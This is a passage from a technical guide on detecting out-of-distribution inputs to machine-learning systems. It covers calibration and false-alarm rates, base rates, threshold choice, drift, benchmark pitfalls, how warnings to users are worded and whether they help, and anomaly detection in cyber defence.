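The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. An engineer has just one such set, and it may give a false alarm rate well above α. At α = 5%, one in twenty calibration sets of 99 inputs gives a true false alarm rate above 9.0%. With 999 inputs, one in twenty gives a rate above 6.2%. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but these miss more of the unfamiliar inputs.

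False alarms can also concentrate on one kind of input. Tractors make up 0.4% of the recogniser's images, so the system could flag every tractor and still keep its overall false-alarm rate at 5%. To prevent this, engineers can calibrate separately for each label the recogniser assigns. *GridAnchor* (2026), a system that checks messages between AI agents running an energy network, calibrates separately for six types of claim. Each group needs enough examples, because with 19 calibration inputs the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

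### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the recogniser receives 10,000 images a day, of which 20 are unfamiliar. Its threshold gives a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 40%, somewhat better than the 33.5% average that Li and colleagues found for the softmax score at the same false alarm rate. The system flags 499 of the 9,980 familiar images and 8 of the 20 unfamiliar ones, so only 1.6% of its 507 flags are correct.

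Better detection alone would hardly change this. Even if the system caught all 20 unfamiliar images, only 3.9% of its flags would be right. People who see a false alarm rate of 5% tend to overlook how rare the unfamiliar inputs are, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Stefan Axelsson with applying this idea to intrusion detection in 2000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a model for detecting malicious commands raised far more false alarms than expected, and attributes them to the base rate.

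A stricter threshold makes each flag more reliable but misses more unfamiliar images. The table assumes that both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, so a detection rate of 40% at a false alarm rate of 5% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.84.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | False flags per day | True flags per day | Misses per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
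| 20% | 71% | 1,996 | 14.2 | 5.8 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 40% | 499 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 18% | 100 | 3.5 | 16.5 | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 10 | 0.9 | 19.1 | 8.2% |

Moving from 5% to 0.1% cuts the reviewers' work from 507 images a day to 11, but they then see about one unfamiliar image a day instead of eight. Catching more unfamiliar images while reviewing fewer images overall requires a score that better separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

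For half of the flags to be right at a detection rate of 40%, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.08%. Engineers with 999 calibration inputs could not set a threshold for that rate, because no p-value would be low enough to trigger a flag. They would need at least 1,247 calibration inputs.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

Flags can be worth reviewing even if most of them are wrong. Suppose reviewing a flagged input costs R, missing an unfamiliar input costs M, and a review always prevents that loss. Reviewing an input is then worthwhile if the probability that it is unfamiliar exceeds R/M. If a review costs $5 and a miss costs $1,000, this threshold is 0.5%, or one input in 200.

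The probability that matters is the one for inputs right at the threshold. The average over all flagged inputs is higher, because it includes the most suspicious ones. By Bayes' rule, a score is worth flagging if

P(score | unfamiliar) / P(score | familiar) > R / (M − R) × (number of familiar inputs) / (number of unfamiliar inputs)

In the example, the right-hand side is 5/995 × 9,980/20, or about 2.5. The best threshold is therefore the score that is 2.5 times as common among unfamiliar images as among familiar ones, which gives a false alarm rate of about 9%. Reviews and misses then cost about $14,100 a day, compared with $14,500 at a false alarm rate of 5%, $17,000 at 1% and $20,000 with no detector. Because the daily cost differs little between 5% and 9%, rough cost estimates are good enough. But if a review costs $20 instead of $5, the best false alarm rate drops to 0.9%.

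Engineers need test examples of unfamiliar inputs to estimate the left-hand side. They also need to estimate how common such inputs are, which they can do by having people check a random sample of the images the system receives.

Reviewers may not have time for 900 flags a day, even if each is worth reviewing. The threshold then has to be based on how many flags they can handle, so a team that can review 100 images a day needs a false alarm rate of about 1%. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) takes this approach on a computer network with 2,492 detectors. Fixed p-value thresholds of 0.02 and 0.003 produced about 50 and 14 alerts a minute, while a threshold that adapted to stay within a set alert rate produced 0.43 a minute.

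### Running many checks at once

Checking every pair of 20 factors takes 190 checks. If each check had a 5% false alarm rate and the checks were independent, 99.99% of familiar inputs would fail at least one. Even with a 0.1% rate per check, 17% would.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of checks. It works even if the checks depend on one another. But with 190 checks and a total rate of 5%, each check can flag an input only if its p-value is about 0.00026 or less, and getting p-values that small requires at least 3,799 calibration inputs.

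Engineers can avoid this by combining the checks before calibration. For each input, they find the pair of feature values whose training count is lowest relative to the number expected under independence, and use that shortfall as a single score. Every calibration input goes through the same 190 checks, so the ranking already reflects how often a familiar input fails at least one. Engineers can combine several detectors in the same way if they first convert the detectors' scores to a common scale, using familiar inputs from outside the calibration set.

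Large batches of inputs also produce many false flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of flags that are false, known as the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values of the *m* inputs in the batch from smallest to largest.
2. Choose *q*, the acceptable share of false flags, and find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Flag the *k* inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if there is no such *k*.

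Suppose a batch of ten inputs has p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.035, 0.038 and six above 0.2, and *q* is 10%. The limits for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The procedure flags all four because the fourth p-value is below its limit, even though the third is above its own.

The procedure works well when anomalies are easy to recognise. On a public data set from the Space Shuttle, Hennhöfer and colleagues set *q* to 20% and used 1,000 calibration inputs. The procedure caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its flags were false.

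For the recogniser's 10,000 daily images, it would almost never flag anything. With 999 calibration inputs and *q* at 10%, at least 100 images would need the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, for it to flag any. Typically about ten familiar images would have that p-value, and at most 20 unfamiliar ones could. More calibration inputs would remove this obstacle, but the detector would still rank too many familiar images above the unfamiliar ones.

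Conformal p-values are not independent, because they are all computed from the same calibration set. If the highest scores in that set happen to be low, every new input looks more unusual than it should. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below *q* on average. However, Fisher's combination test, a common way to check whether a batch contains any outliers, raises too many false alarms. With large samples and three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, its false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

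Trying several thresholds and keeping the one with the best results also invalidates the usual guarantees. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives limits on the share of flags that are false. These limits hold for all thresholds at once, so engineers can look at the results before choosing one.

### Withholding classes, conditions and combinations

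Engineers can calibrate the detector with familiar inputs alone, but they need unfamiliar ones to measure its detection rate. They can create these by withholding part of the data, as in the RarePlanes experiment, and retraining both the recogniser and the detector. They might withhold a class (all tractors), a condition (all night images) or a combination (snow by day), using the coverage counts described earlier to choose the combinations. Because the withheld images are already labelled, engineers can also measure how often the recogniser gets them wrong.

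A detector trained on some kinds of unfamiliar input should also be tested on others. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much the choice of test data changes the results. They trained simple linear detectors on embeddings of familiar and OOD images, then tested the detectors either on new images from an OOD data set used in training or on images from one left out of training entirely.

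| Familiar data | No OOD data used (AUROC) | Tested on an OOD data set used in training (AUROC) | Tested on a new OOD data set (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

On CIFAR-100, the training made the detector worse at recognising a new kind of OOD image, although the usual test showed a large improvement. The detector had mainly learned to recognise particular data sets. Lee and Kang found that test scores were not inflated in this way when they used a separate OOD data set to choose just one constant, so such modest tuning seems safe.

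Engineers should also repeat the test on several trained versions of the model. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network from different random starting points. The network's accuracy barely changed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. But at a false alarm rate of 5%, nearest-neighbour distance detected an average of 19% of house-number images, with a standard deviation of 19 points. The ranking of seven detectors also changed between versions.

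The test images also need checking. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found a duplicate of an ImageNet picture in Places, a collection long used as OOD data for ImageNet. It also measured how similar each image in the older OOD collections is to ImageNet, and between 93.7% and 99.3% of them passed a threshold that 95% of ImageNet images pass. The test counts it as an error when a detector accepts such an image, but accepting it may be reasonable.

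### Near and far OOD in current benchmarks

A single average can hide a detector's failure on near-OOD inputs. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested a detector based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, FPR@95 was 0.01% on handwritten digits but 60.1% on CIFAR-10, for an average of about 30%.

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tests 23 detectors on OpenOOD (everyday photographs) and two newer benchmarks, OpenMIBOOD (medical images) and ICONIC-444 (industrial inspection). The table gives average AUROCs for five of the detectors. PRISM, the paper's own method, applies a Mahalanobis distance to embeddings from many layers and also measures the part of those embeddings that familiar data don't explain.

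| Detector | Everyday photographs | Medical images | Industrial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Energy | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mahalanobis distance, embeddings scaled to length 1 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| GRAM | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| PRISM | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

PRISM had the best overall average, but no detector was best everywhere. On SSB-Hard, a near-OOD set for ImageNet, PRISM had an AUROC of 0.69 and an FPR@95 of 82.7%. An older variant of Mahalanobis distance did better, with an AUROC of 0.75 and an FPR@95 of 70.8%, but it would still miss most of the pictures in that set.

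Inputs far from the training data need their own test because they are not always easier to detect than near ones. Krumpl and colleagues found that several scores based on logits did worse on some "extreme" OOD images, which have nothing to do with the task. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) studied networks that first locate objects in a picture and then label them. With the softmax score, one network found 11.0% of unknown objects that resembled its known classes but only 5.7% of those that did not, probably because the network often fails to locate very strange objects, so the detector has nothing to score.

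Inputs close to the training data deserve particular attention because the model can still fail badly on them. Hofmann and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise BBC articles that often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

### Are simple methods enough for far OOD?

*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical imaging company VUNO, tested whether detecting far OOD inputs requires deep learning. It used 61,143 images to compare two methods of separating ordinary colour photographs of the retina from everything else, including X-rays, skin photographs and other kinds of eye scan. The simpler method computed 39 features, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark, and passed them to a classifier made of 100 decision trees. The other was an 18-layer neural network.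 Both had an AUROC of 1.000, including on an external test set.

The result supports using a simple filter to catch wrong files before they reach a diagnostic model. It doesn't show that the filter would catch a new kind of wrong file, because both methods were trained on thousands of images that were not retinal photographs. Two collections of skin and endoscopy images in the external test set were also sources of training data. Lee and Kang's results show that a fair test would leave whole collections out of the training data.

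Staff can understand a warning from the simple method, such as "the image is not round", and this is a better reason to prefer it than speed, which is a weak one. Without loading, the simple method took 16 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and the network took 10. With loading, they took 31 and 183 milliseconds, but loading the model and the image accounted for 173 of the network's 183, and a running service has to load the model only once.

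### Detection at the working threshold

The eye study also shows why AUROC is not enough. At half resolution, the simple method's AUROC on the external test set was 1.000, but its accuracy at the fixed threshold of 0.5 was 98.5%, or about 230 errors in 15,234 images. These errors came from a badly placed threshold, since the scores ranked the images almost perfectly. Even the accuracy figure overstates how well the method worked, because 96% of the external images were not retinal photographs, and a filter that rejected everything would have been right on all of those.

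Engineers should therefore report the false alarm rate and detection rate at the threshold they intend to use. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 5%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, measures the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. Mahalanobis distance did badly on this measure overall, even though its AUROC was useful for some kinds of anomaly.

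If the intended false alarm rate is 0.1%, a test with 1,000 familiar inputs would produce about one false alarm, too few to measure the rate. Estimating it to within roughly 20% would take about 100,000 inputs. Similarly, if a detector catches 20 of 50 unfamiliar inputs, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%.

### Errors avoided

The final measure is how many wrong answers the flags catch. Suppose the recogniser is wrong on half of the unfamiliar images and 2% of the familiar ones. The detector's 8 true flags then catch about 4 errors, and its 499 false flags catch about 10 more, if the flagged familiar images are no harder than other familiar images. Reviewing 507 images chosen at random would catch about 11 errors, so the detector catches only three or four more a day for the same effort. A test plan should include this comparison and a second one, in which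 reviewers check the 507 images with the lowest softmax probability.

The choice of measure can change which score looks best. On HAC, a data set of human, animal and cartoon actions, Liu and colleagues found that the softmax score had a higher AUROC than the energy score. But with each threshold set to accept 95% of correct answers, the softmax score also accepted 67% of mistakes, compared with 59% for energy. The percentages are consistent with a test containing 39 mistakes. If so, the difference is three mistakes and could easily be due to chance.

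### Recalibrating after drift

A threshold becomes outdated when familiar inputs change. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) calibrated detectors on training data for a 10% false alarm rate in 96 settings, but the rate averaged 19.4% on test data. Part of this gap may be because detectors fit the examples they were built from more closely than new ones, which is another reason to use a separate calibration set.

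Sometimes only the mix of familiar inputs changes. Suppose the recogniser's detector flags 14.5% of buses and 4.5% of other vehicles. If buses make up 5% of traffic, the false alarm rate is 5%. If their share rises to 40%, the rate becomes 8.5%. Engineers can correct this without new calibration images by adding up weights instead of counting images. Each calibration bus gets a weight of 8 (40%/5%) and every other vehicle a weight of 0.63 (60%/95%). Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that this works only for inputs that the calibration set covers, so weighting cannot help if the set has no images of snow at night.

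To detect drift, engineers can combine the p-values of successive inputs into a running total of evidence. One version starts at 1 and multiplies by 0.5/√p for each input, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are valid given all earlier ones, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 without drift is at most 1%. Three inputs in a row with p-values of 0.01 would bring it from 1 to 125. However, the total tends to shrink when there is no drift, and after 1,000 ordinary inputs it is usually so close to zero that later drift would take a long time to detect. Hennhöfer and colleagues therefore also provide a version that keeps restarting.

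When the alarm sounds, people should check a random sample of recent inputs and use the familiar ones as the new calibration set. Using every input that the detector did not flag would take less work, but it leaves out the familiar inputs with the highest scores, so each update lowers the threshold. If the false alarm rate starts at 5%, one such update raises it to 9.8%, and ten raise it to 43%.

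Detectors that update themselves can fail in a similar way. Some store inputs they consider OOD and compare new inputs with them. When no OOD inputs arrive for a while, such a detector stores the most unusual familiar inputs. Similar familiar inputs then look suspicious, so it stores those too. Balachandran found that when OOD inputs were few and came in bursts, familiar inputs made up over 90% of the store, and AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. Comparing each candidate for the store with a fixed set of familiar inputs kept that share to 11% or less, but the detector then did no better than one that never updated.

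Balachandran also proves that no automatic method can fully solve the problem. If odd-looking inputs become more common, either the familiar inputs have drifted or more foreign ones are arriving, and both changes can produce exactly the same unlabelled data. A method that avoids false alarms in the first case must miss some foreign inputs in the second. Someone has to look at a sample of the inputs to find out which has happened.

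## Telling the user, and whether the warning helps

A warning that reads only "low reliability" leaves the user to guess what is wrong and what to do about it. A useful flag contains five things:

- The fact that the input is unfamiliar, not that the answer is wrong.
- The respect in which it is unfamiliar, such as the combination of snow and night.
- The data it was compared with, such as the recogniser's 10,000 training images.
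- How unusual it is, as a count or a rank among past inputs. A raw distance or energy means nothing to most users.
- What to do next.

Each detection method supplies only some of the information for a warning. A combination count identifies the features that rarely occur together, a nearest-neighbour search finds past cases to show, and a calibration set provides the input's rank. Engineers who rely on a softmax or energy score get only the rank, so they need another method to find out why the input is unusual.

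### COMPASS as a worked design

Lahiry, Banday and colleagues (2026), in *COMPASS*, describe a system whose messages contain most of these parts. COMPASS recommends settings for programs that run on supercomputers, such as how many processors to use. It attaches a label to each recommendation as follows:

1. Find the 20 nearest training examples and average their distances from the recommended settings.
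2. Do the same for every validation example (a past case kept out of training). The unfamiliarity score is the share of validation examples whose average distance is no greater than that of the recommendation.
3. If the score is above 0.99, label the recommendation "unsupported" and stop.
4. Otherwise, have five models trained on altered copies of the data predict the result, and rank their disagreement against the validation examples in the same way.
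5. If either rank is above 0.95, label the recommendation "caution". If neither is, label it "trusted".

COMPASS explains each label in a sentence. For an unsupported recommendation, it tells the user that there are no nearby training samples and that "Only 1% of past examples looked this unfamiliar or worse." The "caution" label has one explanation for when there are few similar past cases and another for when there are several but the models' predictions differ. COMPASS also lists the past cases within a set distance of the recommendation. If there are too few, it suggests which settings to try next so that the model can learn from the results.

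Because COMPASS checks two ranks, up to 10% of familiar settings get a caution or worse, not 5%.

One of the published messages also shows how such a sentence can mislead. It labels a recommendation "trusted", reports more than 380 similar training samples, and says that a score of 0.91 means the settings are closer to the training data than "many validation cases". The score actually means that the settings are at least as far from the training data as 91% of the validation cases. An accurate wording, such as "further from past data than nine in ten past cases", would be much less reassuring.

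The count of 380 similar samples also seems inconsistent with the score. By default, a past case counts as similar only if its distance is in the lowest 5% of validation distances. If 380 cases were that close, the 20 nearest would be too, and the score would be at most about 0.05. The example presumably used other settings, since users can change both the number of neighbours and the cut-off. A message that counts similar cases should therefore include how similar they are, because a loose cut-off can make almost anything look well supported.

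On real hardware, trusted settings had running times within about 7% of the prediction. Showing that the labels separate good predictions from bad ones would also require the same figure for unsupported settings. Lahiry and colleagues validated the recommendations by recovering hidden values, matching known results and running programs, none of which measures whether users make better choices with the labels.

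### A message for the snow-and-night image

The aerial recogniser could show this message for the truck on snow at night, with invented figures for the ranking and the closest images:

> This image shows unfamiliar conditions, snow at night. Only 4 of the 10,000 training images show both, although 800 show snow and 2,000 show night. Of 999 familiar images kept for comparison, 6 looked at least this unusual. The suggested label is "truck", but nobody has measured how accurate the recogniser is in these conditions. The thermal image or a second analyst could help check the label before you rely on it. The closest training images are 4 of snow at night, 9 of snow at dusk and 7 of desert at night.

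COMPASS would classify this image as unsupported because it ranks above 99% of the familiar ones. The message names the combination because a warning about snow alone would puzzle an analyst who knows that the recogniser was trained on plenty of snow images. If the engineers have kept snow at night out of the training data and measured the recogniser's accuracy on it, that accuracy should replace the sentence saying nobody has measured it, and is probably the most useful number they could give.

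The message gives both a count of training examples that show snow at night and the input's distance from the training data, but the low count may not explain the high distance. Dirt on the lens could cause the high distance, and the count would still be low. Unless the system has checked that the combination explains the distance, it should call snow at night a possible reason.

Physicians' reactions to similar messages suggest that wording needs testing. Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, showed four radiologists and four other physicians mock-ups of an AI that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. When an X-ray looked like a child's, an alert warned that it was unlike the training data. All four non-radiologists wanted this alert in a future system, but only one radiologist did. Four of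 the eight said it led them to disregard the AI's suggestion. One had to read it several times to understand it, and another called it a nuisance for the AI to be "making an excuse for itself".

A longer version added examples of typical training X-rays, and no participant described them as useful. This is some evidence against showing past cases, although these examples were not the X-rays closest to the patient's. Three participants thought examples might help in other situations, such as when the disease is rare or the doctor is junior.

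A related alert marked cases where the AI had based its answer on an unusual part of the image. One physician took the alert to mean that the AI had reached "some brilliant conclusion". "Unusual" can sound like praise, so a message should say outright that the answer may be less reliable.

### What people do without a warning

Warnings would add little if people already relied less on a model when its inputs were unfamiliar, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that in Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!*, people relied on the model more on out-of-distribution inputs, where the model did worse.

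Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, found that the answer depends on the task. They recruited 1,296 online participants for each of three tasks and gave each participant ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases, without saying which were which. The first task was to predict whether a criminal defendant would break the terms of release before trial, and the second, based on the COMPAS records, was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The models for these two tasks had trained only on people aged at least 25 or 26, so younger defendants were the unfamiliar cases. The third task was to identify a person's profession from a short biography, and the unfamiliar cases were biographies of under 281 characters.

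Participants agreed with the AI less often on unfamiliar defendants, including when it was wrong, but more often on unfamiliar biographies. Designers therefore can't count on users to notice unfamiliar inputs by themselves.

### Whether warnings improve decisions

The most direct test found that warnings improved decisions. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues had people adjust an AI's numerical predictions in online experiments. They expected people to adjust predictions for familiar and unfamiliar inputs by amounts that were too similar. For example, if the AI's predictions are 2 too low on familiar inputs and 10 too low on unfamiliar ones, someone who adds 6 every time is off by 4 on both.

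Participants failed to tell the two kinds of input apart well enough. Those who saw a mixture made predictions 143–176% further from the best possible ones than those who saw only one kind. In a second experiment, a warning on unfamiliar inputs reduced this distance by 35% on average. An "endorsement" on familiar inputs reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. If the 49% reduction applied to the errors in the first experiment, participants who saw a mixture would still be 24–41% further off than those who saw only one kind.

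In a third experiment, the benefit held for inputs only slightly outside the range of the training data. However, the warnings in *Warnings and Endorsements* were based directly on whether the feature values were outliers, so they would always have been correct. The results show that people can benefit from accurate warnings, but not whether they would benefit from a detector whose flags are mostly wrong.

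Studies in medicine have mostly found that warnings change trust without improving decisions. In a second study by Radensky and colleagues, 33 radiologists each judged nine X-rays with alerts available and nine without. The alerts marked suggestions in which the AI's confidence was very high or very low, rather than unfamiliar inputs. They did not significantly affect accuracy, and the radiologists did not clearly prefer the assistant with alerts. The study had little chance of finding a benefit, because each radiologist saw only four alerts and their first answers on such X-rays were already right about seven times in eight.

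Radensky and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by another team that gave people information about a model's training data. When the input image was abnormal, these people were less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but their accuracy did not improve. This can happen if people replace a wrong recommendation with a wrong answer of their own, or if they also reject some correct recommendations.

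In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested confidence scores with 28 healthcare professionals making decisions about breast cancer. Low scores reduced their trust in the AI and their agreement with it, and slowed diagnosis. High scores increased trust so much that the professionals relied on the AI too heavily and became less accurate.

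General information about an AI's weaknesses may help users a little. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people classified about 31.2 of 40 items correctly without AI help and 31.6 when they saw only the AI's decisions. They got 32.6 right with an AI that also assessed its own strengths and weaknesses, and 33.0 with one that stated its confidence. Both of these scores were a statistically significant improvement over working without AI, but the extra information added only about one correct answer in 40 compared with seeing the decisions alone.

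### Showing, delaying or withholding the answer

The system can show its answer next to the warning, delay it until the user has recorded their own answer, or withhold it. Showing the answer helps the user when it is right, but may also draw them towards a wrong one. Delaying it reduces this risk but takes time, which may be short in command settings. Withholding it removes the risk but also deprives the user of correct answers.

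In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested withholding an AI's wrong predictions from clinicians. Each of 259 clinicians treated nine simulated patients with acute breathing failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them. They treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. For half of the clinicians, the system replaced its wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you".

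When the AI was wrong about a condition, clinicians' treatment decisions were 50% accurate if they saw its prediction, compared with 62% without AI. Withholding the prediction restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message left conditions untreated significantly more often than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.

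After the three cases without AI, the clinicians who would see this deferral message had to confirm that a deferral did not necessarily mean the AI thought the condition was absent. Some may still have read a deferral that way, or they may have settled on another condition that the AI showed as likely. A deferral message should therefore remind users that the condition is still possible at the point when they make their decision.

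A study of wildlife photographs gave more support to withholding the AI's prediction. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people whether 80 photographs from automatic cameras contained an animal. The AI was unsure about all of them. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with its prediction, and 20 with both. People were significantly more accurate when they were told about the deferral but not the prediction. However, Bondi and colleagues had balanced the photographs so that the AI was right on only half of them. Its predictions were therefore no better than chance, and hiding them took away no useful information.

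In the study of clinicians, the system used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would withhold very different answers. In the earlier example, the recogniser's detector flags 507 images a day, and the recogniser mislabels only about 14 of them. Withholding every flagged label would hide about 493 correct labels, or 97% of those flagged.

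Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also support showing the answer. They found it best to automate the cases where the AI is confident and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. One reason is that people tended to underweight the AI's predictions, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information.

Showing the label with a warning is therefore a sensible default for the aerial recogniser. Withholding it makes more sense where no label can be right, as with the ferry, or where the model usually fails on similar inputs in tests. Delaying the label may be a good compromise when a mistake would be serious, but there is less evidence for it. All 33 radiologists recorded their own opinion before they saw the AI's, both with and without alerts, so that study could not measure the effect of the delay.

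### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alarms when they are frequent and mostly false. Only 8 of the recogniser's 507 daily flags are correct, so a reviewer sees about 62 false flags for every true one. If reviewers skip half of the flags, the share of unfamiliar images they examine falls from 40% to 20%, even though the detector works as well as before.

Analysts tired of frequent false warnings might also lose so much trust in the recogniser that they ignore its correct labels on images without flags. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that both very high and very low trust in an AI led to worse decisions.

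None of these experiments measured fatigue. Radensky and colleagues name it as a problem in healthcare, but their sessions lasted less than an hour, and participants saw unusual cases far more often than they would in a hospital. People's accuracy on a few dozen cases in one sitting is weak evidence of how much attention they would pay to flags after six months of seeing them daily.

Engineers can reduce the number of warnings by sending one message for a whole flight over snow at night, instead of one per image. They can also interrupt the analyst only for images above the 99th percentile and put a small mark on those above the 95th. To check whether reviewers are paying less attention, engineers can add images they know are unfamiliar to the system and record each month how many of the resulting flags reviewers act on.

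### The meaning of an absent flag

The absence of a warning is only slight evidence that an input is familiar, though users may take it as a sign that the input is familiar and the answer is right. In the example, 1 image in 500 is unfamiliar overall. Of the 9,493 images the detector does not flag, 12 are unfamiliar, or about 1 in 790.

The second inference is no better, because most mistakes are on familiar images. If the recogniser mislabels 2% of familiar images and half of unfamiliar ones, about 196 unflagged labels are wrong each day, 190 of them on familiar images. Removing the flagged images leaves the error rate at 2.1%, to one decimal place.

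Research suggests that reassuring users can do harm. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions, and high confidence scores made the breast cancer professionals less accurate. A label such as "trusted" in COMPASS could have the same effect, though nobody has tested the label on users.

DiSorbo and colleagues also tested endorsements of familiar inputs. Every unfamiliar input carried a warning, so the endorsements added no information beyond the absence of a warning. Yet adding them to the warnings increased the reduction in error from 35% to 49%. People seem to have relied too little on the absence of a warning, not too much. This evidence is indirect, since the experiment did not ask participants what they thought an absent warning meant. It also had no unfamiliar inputs without warnings, so participants could not be misled by a missing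 one.

If a detector misses 12 of 20 unfamiliar images, it would be a mistake for the interface to endorse every unflagged image. The interface could instead display "No unfamiliar features found. In tests, this check missed 60% of unfamiliar images."

### When the person is unfamiliar with the input too

Handing an unfamiliar input to a person helps only if the person does better than the model. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes a system that sends every input flagged as out-of-distribution (OOD) to a person, because the AI is less reliable on such inputs. It cites a study in which four-year-old children beat leading image recognisers on OOD pictures. But people have a lifetime of practice at recognising objects, which they don't have at many other tasks.

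In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, some participants worked without AI help. The table compares their accuracy with the AI's. "Familiar" and "unfamiliar" refer to the AI's training data.

| Task | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
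| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On the two tasks about defendants, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, people and AI both judged the unfamiliar cases poorly. Handing these cases to people would have raised accuracy by about one percentage point on the first task and lowered it by nearly two on the second. On the task about professions, people did better on the unfamiliar biographies than on the familiar ones, but the AI was still more accurate. The participants were online workers, so judges or recruiters might do better.

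These figures don't isolate the effect of participants' lack of experience. Young defendants may be harder for anyone to predict, and the study did not measure how familiar participants were with each kind of case. To find out whether a handover helps, engineers need to measure their users' accuracy on the kinds of input the system flags.

Analysts are likely to share the system's inexperience with snow at night. If the training images are missing because crews seldom fly on winter nights, the analysts will have seen few such images either. An warning that asks "any analyst" to check the label could then just produce a second guess. The warning should name someone who has worked with such images, or another source of evidence, such as a thermal camera or a second pass in daylight. If neither is available, the warning should say so, and the analyst can then report the vehicle as unidentified.

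## Use in cyber defence, where inputs change and attackers adapt

Malware detectors classify programs as harmless or malicious, and intrusion detectors look for attacks in network traffic. Both are a hard test for unfamiliarity scores because their inputs keep changing. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) describe each Android app by a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests. In a collection of apps from 2021 to 2024, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period did not appear in the training year. A system that flagged every app with a new string would probably flag most apps.

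Harmless software changes along with malware. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compared Android apps from 2013 with later ones and found that the features of harmless apps had changed more than those of malicious ones. Malware authors also adapt their programs to resemble harmless ones, as *DRMD* (2025) notes. A system that flags unfamiliar programs will therefore often flag harmless ones, and it can miss malware that looks familiar.

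### Finding novelty and finding attacks

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organisations used machine learning to detect intrusions, despite years of research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic and reports whatever differs from it. This works only if attacks are unusual and most unusual traffic is malicious. A new backup program that copies a company's files overnight is unusual but harmless, while an intruder with a stolen password may do nothing that looks odd.

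Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that normal traffic varies widely, that errors have serious consequences, and that researchers lacked realistic test data. Operators cannot work out what happened just from a report that something is unusual.

Later work has answered part of this. Two systems described below, Transcendent and CADE, use novelty to decide whether to trust a classifier trained on labelled examples, rather than treating novelty itself as a sign of an attack. CADE also lists the features that make an input unusual, which helps the operator start investigating. Researchers now have large collections of Android apps with known dates for testing.

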